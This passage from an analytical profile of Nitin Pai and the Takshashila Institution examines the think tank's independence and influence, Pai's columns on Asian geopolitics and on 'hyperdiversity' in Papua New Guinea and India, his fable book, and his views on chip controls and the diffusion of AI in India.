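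He answered that people who assume a donor must have bought an opinion are projecting their own values onto others. He added that a small institution has little to lose by saying what it thinks. Neither point proves much. Attacks from several sides don't prove much either, since partisans attack nearly everyone, but they do make it less likely that Takshashila was quietly working for one party. The more plausible criticism concerns ideology. Forbes India recommended him as a foreign policy thinker "whether you agree with his right-of-centre views or not", in a passage that Takshashila reproduces in *Nitin Pai featured in Forbes India's list of smart doers and thinkers*.

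Pai thinks Takshashila can work with politicians and remain independent. It deals with all parties because it considers engaging with the political process an important way to get results in a democracy. Jay Panda, then an MP for a regional party in Odisha, suggested one of its safeguards, an ombudsman to hear complaints.

Pai liked the idea of an ombudsman because Takshashila had to be independent and also appear so to the people it wanted to persuade. Anyone can write to the ombudsman, a trustee who has no part in management. People can also report anonymously, according to Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Ombudsman* page.

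Takshashila's first ombudsman, Rajadhyaksha, and its current one, Wagle, are both co-founders, and Wagle has been Pai's friend since their time in Singapore. They may be fair, but a stranger with a complaint about Pai would have more confidence in an outsider.

### Evidence of influence

When Ravichander asked Pai for a success story, he replied that "the more successful the story, the less we talk about it". He said that good advisers make their recommendations in private and that decision-makers often take the credit when things go well. This is a fair description of how advice works, but it also means that outsiders can't tell from silence whether an adviser had great influence or none.

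Takshashila's strongest public claim to policy influence concerns space. In 2020 it presented a proposal in Delhi to separate the policymaking, regulatory and service roles of ISRO, India's space agency. According to the timeline, the government liberalised the sector "a few months later". The proposal may have influenced the reform, but the timing doesn't prove it, because the government could already have been planning the change or listening to others who wanted it. An official's account of using the proposal would settle the matter, and a draft that borrowed from it might too.

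Firmer evidence shows that officials have wanted to hear from Takshashila. Shambhavi Naik, its head of research, testified to an Indian parliamentary committee in 2019 on a bill to regulate DNA technology. In 2022 Manoj Kewalramani, who leads its work on China, testified about China's zero-Covid policy to a commission that advises the US Congress. An invitation to testify shows that a researcher has a reputation, though legislators hear many witnesses and ignore many of them.

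People connected with Takshashila have also held senior government posts. Nageswaran later became the Indian government's chief economic adviser. Takshashila Institution's *Welcome to Takshashila* page names Bibek Debroy, who chaired the prime minister's economic advisory council, among its former councillors. Both were established economists in their own right, so their posts are better evidence of Pai's connections than of Takshashila's achievements. Pai himself made a modest claim in 2015, when he listed credibility "among a small section of India's elite" as one of the institution's main assets.

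The school may have had more effect than the research because it has reached so many people. On Think Tanks' directory entry *Takshashila Institution* classes the institution as a "boundary" organisation that may not be a traditional think tank. The school has 10,000 alumni, but Takshashila Institution's *Support Takshashila* page reports only that "several" students have moved into policy careers, working for politicians, the civil service, charities or companies. A survey of where alumni went, and whether they did anything differently there, would be far better evidence of Takshashila's influence than the timing of a space reform.

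## Newspaper columns, from Asian geopolitics to artificial intelligence

Pai has written regular columns for about as long as he has run Takshashila. The first was Pax Indica, which he wrote for Yahoo! India in 2010 and 2011 at the invitation of Prem Panicker and Amit Varma. Pai says on his website that the column was strongly realist, meaning it viewed foreign policy in terms of power and interests more than ideals. It includes some of his earliest published writing on China, maritime policy and the Indo-Pacific, the Indian and Pacific oceans considered as a single strategic region.

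The Asian Balance also began in 2010 and appeared monthly in Business Standard. Some short biographies still list it as current, but Pai says it ended in 2017. While it was running, he also wrote his column on liberal nationalism for The Hindu. He later wrote a weekly column for ThePrint, publishing more than 100 pieces in two years before going on hiatus. He has also written a monthly column on geopolitics for Sakal, a Marathi newspaper. From September 2019 to August 2020, he wrote a nearly monthly series for the Deccan Herald that presented public questions as household debates.

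Pai's fortnightly column in Mint, The Intersection, is named for his habit of connecting three or more fields, usually technology, geopolitics, economics and global policy. He gives no starting date for it, but it was running by September 2023, when he wrote about covert action. Its subjects vary widely, and in early 2025 they included paid parking (24 February), India's bargaining position with the Trump administration (9 March), American economic statecraft (24 March) and Indian self-sufficiency (7 April).

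### Looking east

In The Asian Balance, Pai argued mainly that India should build much closer ties with East Asia. He thought officials in New Delhi were preoccupied with the country's land borders. He wanted them to look well beyond the Strait of Malacca, which runs between Malaysia and Indonesia, and to rebuild the economic, cultural and political relationships India once had there. He wrote that doing so had "never been more important to our future than it is today".

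In June 2013 Pai argued that China's mistakes had made other countries keener on alliances to balance it, according to the summaries in Business Standard. When Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, Malaysia was slow to ask India for help tracking it. Pai concluded that India needed to work harder at diplomacy in the region and show what it could do.

India had had an official Look East policy since the early 1990s, so Pai was asking the government to take its own policy more seriously. He says that Pax Indica anticipated some of the decade's profound developments. He has a fair case on the general direction, since India, Japan, Australia and the United States revived their security grouping, the Quad, in 2017. But specific events are harder to predict than broad trends. In September 2014, just before the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited India, Pai's column ran under the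 headline "Xi Jinping - $100 bn is coming!", but Xi promised $20 billion over five years.

The column's advice has aged better than its headline, which an editor may have written. Pai told the Modi government to take advantage of Beijing's money "very carefully". In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in the Galwan valley, on the disputed border. By November 2024 Pai was cautiously optimistic about relations again, though he wanted military preparedness to accompany diplomacy.

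### From the balance of power to information networks

Pai came into public policy from telecommunications. He says he could already sense in the mid-2000s that the internet was affecting politics in unexpected ways, but he was then more interested in the classical subject of how power was shifting between states. In recent years he has gone back to information, technology and networks because he wants to know how they affect people's thinking and, through that, their politics.

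In September 2013 Pai wrote about Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service that had spread so widely that it was straining the country's censors. A month later, in "Leave the Net in US hands", he argued that America's constitution, political system, civil society and media would protect free speech and privacy online better than a United Nations body would. Edward Snowden had exposed mass surveillance by the American government only four months earlier, so the argument was weaker on privacy than on free speech. Pai could reply that newspapers had published Snowden's documents, and that a free press was one of the safeguards he was relying on.

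His later work is less about who governs the network and more about how people can use it to affect one another's minds. In February 2024 Pai posted a policy brief on information warfare with an emphasis on "cognitive security", roughly the protection of people's ability to think for themselves. In January 2025 he called TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, an information weapon in Beijing's hands. He described a strategy that used TikTok for offence and the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, for defence.

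A Chinese company can reach the public in many democracies, while most large Western platforms can't operate in China. This imbalance gives Beijing an opportunity to influence opinion abroad. Determining how often Beijing has used it, and whether it changed anyone's opinions, requires evidence from the app itself.

Pai has continued to write about geopolitics since taking up artificial intelligence. Of the 23 posts on the front page of his site in April 2025, about ten dealt with foreign affairs, defence or trade.

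### Hyperdiversity

Another theme of The Intersection is why Indians find it hard to cooperate. Pai thinks diverse societies generally cooperate too little and so provide too few public goods, such as policing and clean air, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. He uses "hyperdiversity" for the level of diversity at which net cooperation becomes negative. Groups then trust each other so little, or are so hostile, that government works badly and public order is fragile.

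His main example is Papua New Guinea, which he discusses in *Lessons on hyper-diversity from the people of Papua New Guinea* (Mint, February 2024). The country has more than 10 million people and over 850 languages. When Pai wrote, it was dealing with a volcanic eruption, urban riots, tribal fighting, shortages of fuel and foreign currency, and a possible secession. Its police had gone on strike over pay the month before.

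In the draft on his site, Pai (2024) traces these troubles to the country's social structure. The basic unit is the *wantok* ("one talk"), a small community whose members share a language. Members trust one another and help each other find jobs. But they also expect their member of parliament to look after the group, so politicians compete to direct money to their own people and neglect national government. Before colonisation, Pai writes, no social structure was larger than a village. At independence in 1975 the people acquired a liberal democratic state, though most could hardly imagine what a "Papua New Guinean" was.

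Pai compares the wantok to the *jati*, India's kinship-based caste group, although wantoks have no ranking or ideology. He sees some of the same politics in India, where parties organise around identity and voters expect local favours. He thinks India does better because religious, ethnic and national identities cut across caste. He recommends a larger shared identity for both countries, which for India he calls "a pluralist Indianness".

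Pai's definition of hyperdiversity is hard to reconcile with his comparison to India. He calls India hyperdiverse too, which should mean that net cooperation there is negative, but he also says Indians cooperate well enough to outperform Papua New Guinea in many areas. He doesn't explain how to measure net cooperation, so readers can't tell whether it is positive or negative in a given country. And if shared identities make the difference, the number of groups can't be decisive by itself.

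Research on public goods has produced similar findings. In "Tribe or Nation?" (2004), the economist Edward Miguel compared two similar rural districts, one in Kenya and one in Tanzania. More diverse communities raised less money for their schools in the Kenyan district, but not in the Tanzanian one. Miguel attributed this to Tanzania's much greater efforts to build a nation, for instance by promoting Swahili as a common language. The finding supports Pai's remedy but casts doubt on his threshold, because it suggests that the same amount of diversity can do a lot of harm or very little, depending on what governments have done about it.

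Geography is another possible explanation for Papua New Guinea's problems. In *Institutional constituents of human well-being in Papua New Guinea*, Filer, Fraenkel and Wood (2021) compared the country's districts and found that most institutional variables were only weakly associated with well-being after allowing for geography. The study doesn't directly test the effect of hyperdiversity, but mountains and swamps can keep languages apart and also make it expensive to build roads and staff schools. A country could therefore have many languages and poor services without the languages causing the poor services. Pai mentions the villages' isolation, but treats it as a reason they never merged into anything larger.

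Pai also paints a rather bleak picture of the country, calling it a "tribal society wrapped in a Westminster style political system". The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, agrees that there were about 850 languages and no centralised kingdoms before colonisation, but it also describes ocean-going canoes that would have greatly increased trade among the communities of the northern coast and islands. That doesn't fit well with self-sufficient villages. In the essay *Crisis and Identity in Contemporary Papua New Guinea*, an anthropologist complains that outsiders still imagine a Stone Age society when the country is modern and has "a vibrant democracy".

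The idea is more useful when he applies it to everyday life in India. In December 2023 he argued that caste and community boundaries restrict the flow of credit to entrepreneurs. A month later he recommended communal dining as the easiest way to break down old barriers. In September 2024 he called bad traffic "anti-national", arguing that people who are angry with each other can hardly be a nation. These arguments rest only on the more ordinary claim that strangers in India don't trust one another enough, which doesn't require a threshold.

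### Fables for citizens

Pai's book *The Nitopadesha* (2023) uses stories to address the same problem. The title means roughly "teachings of policy" and echoes the Hitopadesha, a version of the Panchatantra, the classic Indian collection of animal fables. Pai told Rajagopalan and listeners at the Mercatus Center that he was 42 before he realised the Panchatantra was written to educate princes. He said India had plenty of books on statecraft but none on "citizen-craft", the duties of people who live in a republic.

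Pai divided his book into four parts. The first is about how citizens live with the state and with one another, and uses animals that fly, crawl or swim to represent a diverse society. The second teaches economics without using the word, and covers the effects of capping a price. The third presents ethical dilemmas, and the fourth asks which policies citizens should demand. In one story, a decent newcomer replaces a corrupt old ruler and gradually becomes just like him. Pai concludes that people must criticise even a leader they love and voted for, because otherwise they fail the leader as well.

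Rajagopalan asked whether the stories would get lost in a country made up of so many small groups. Pai didn't think so, and pointed to the Indian epics, which began as oral tradition. According to the Takshashila Institution, a Kannada edition followed in 2024, which should help the book reach people who don't read English. It is difficult to test whether fables make anyone a better citizen, but they probably reach some people who would never read a policy brief.

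### Chips and artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence is a small part of Pai's output, the subject of only one of those 23 posts from 2024 and 2025. He has written more often about the technology contest between America and China. In *Geopolitical power is now seen to flow from the pins of microchips*, published in Mint in March 2024, he explained why security officials had taken an interest in semiconductors. Washington had been tightening restrictions on its own chip industry's dealings with China since the summer of 2022. It was also pressing Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany to limit sales of manufacturing equipment, parts, raw materials and servicing. He described the aim as stopping China from using American technology against American interests.

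His attitude to technology is clearest in a reply to Marc Andreessen, the American venture capitalist, who published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Andreessen's firm summarises it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) as a case for technology as a force for growth, progress and abundance. Pai agreed with much of this. In his Mint column *The techno-optimist's agenda must heed the consequences too*, he praised free markets and human ingenuity, which he thought could often fix the problems it created. But he believed the manifesto "undermines the very cause it seeks to promote". On his site he summed up his position as a belief that the steering wheel matters more than the accelerator.

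The metaphor leaves unclear who should steer. During his years in government, Pai had grown sceptical of officials who intervene in markets, and steering a technology usually requires somebody to intervene.

*India Can Play a Role in Shaping How AI Diffuses Through Society* (Pai, 2025) appeared on 10 February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model, one that anyone can download and run. The model came close to the best American systems of the time, and Pai argued that it had discredited the American industry's claims to unbeatable supremacy. If anyone with above-average computer skills can deploy a nearly state-of-the-art model, having built one is less of an advantage. Pai expected more of the value to come from using AI well, and expected this change much sooner than people had thought.

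Pai compared AI to fire, electricity and computing, as a general purpose technology that spreads through every part of an economy. He thought its benefits compound, so countries and firms that adopt it early could stay ahead for a long time. He therefore thought India should consider how it adopts AI as much as how it builds it. In his view, public policy can influence how a technology spreads, so the government can shape how people use AI without having to win the race to invent it.

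History offers some support for Pai's argument. Fortune (2025) applied to India the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who finds that leadership among great powers has depended less on breakthroughs than on the capacity to use technology at scale. But Pai's argument also depends on companies continuing to release good models for free and on India having the chips to run them. In his column on microchips, Pai describes how easily a government can cut off the supply.

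Pai's welcome for the opening that DeepSeek had created is also in tension with his views on China, since two weeks earlier he was calling TikTok a weapon. A chatbot that explains history to schoolchildren could influence them at least as much as a video feed. An open model is safer in one respect, because its maker needn't see Indians' data or control later changes. Indians can run the model on their own computers and retrain it, but they would still have to find any slant it came with.

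Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, argues that India should build its own AI. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026, he said that India's enthusiasm for ChatGPT was no measure of success. Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) reports that he compared the present to the colonial period, when India exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. India now exports data and imports intelligence, he said, and risks becoming a digital colony. On this view, the wide adoption that Pai wants could increase that risk if the tools are foreign.

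Raghavan sells Indian models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. Nitin Desai, an economist who doesn't sell models, raised a similar worry in *Four priorities for India's AI policy* (Business Standard, 2026), writing that India needs a policy framework to avoid depending on others. The cotton comparison applies best to services that run on a foreign company's servers and less well to models Indians have already downloaded, though they would still depend on someone abroad for new ones.

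It is unclear whether Pai's position has changed since February 2025, but people around him were making much the same case in 2026. In a Mint column that April, V. Anantha Nageswaran, his Takshashila co-founder and the government's chief economic adviser, and Debjani Ghosh, a former head of India's software industry association, argued that the race was moving from building the most advanced models to spreading their use. The Goan's *India's AI pivot* says they saw India's opening in its digital public infrastructure, its many small businesses and the demand for services in Indian languages. Nageswaran's office also prepares the government's Economic Survey, which had warned in January against pursuing scale for its own sake. The survey's chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* cites limits on capital, computing capacity and energy, and prefers separate approaches for different sectors.

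This is official support for something close to Pai's view, but it is hardly independent, given how long he and Nageswaran have been arguing about policy together. Ghosh has since been less willing to choose between frontier research and diffusion, telling the Carnegie Endowment that this was the wrong debate and that India needed both. Pai's position in 2025 was compatible with hers, since he asked for "as much" attention to adoption as to building and did not say how India should divide its money between them.
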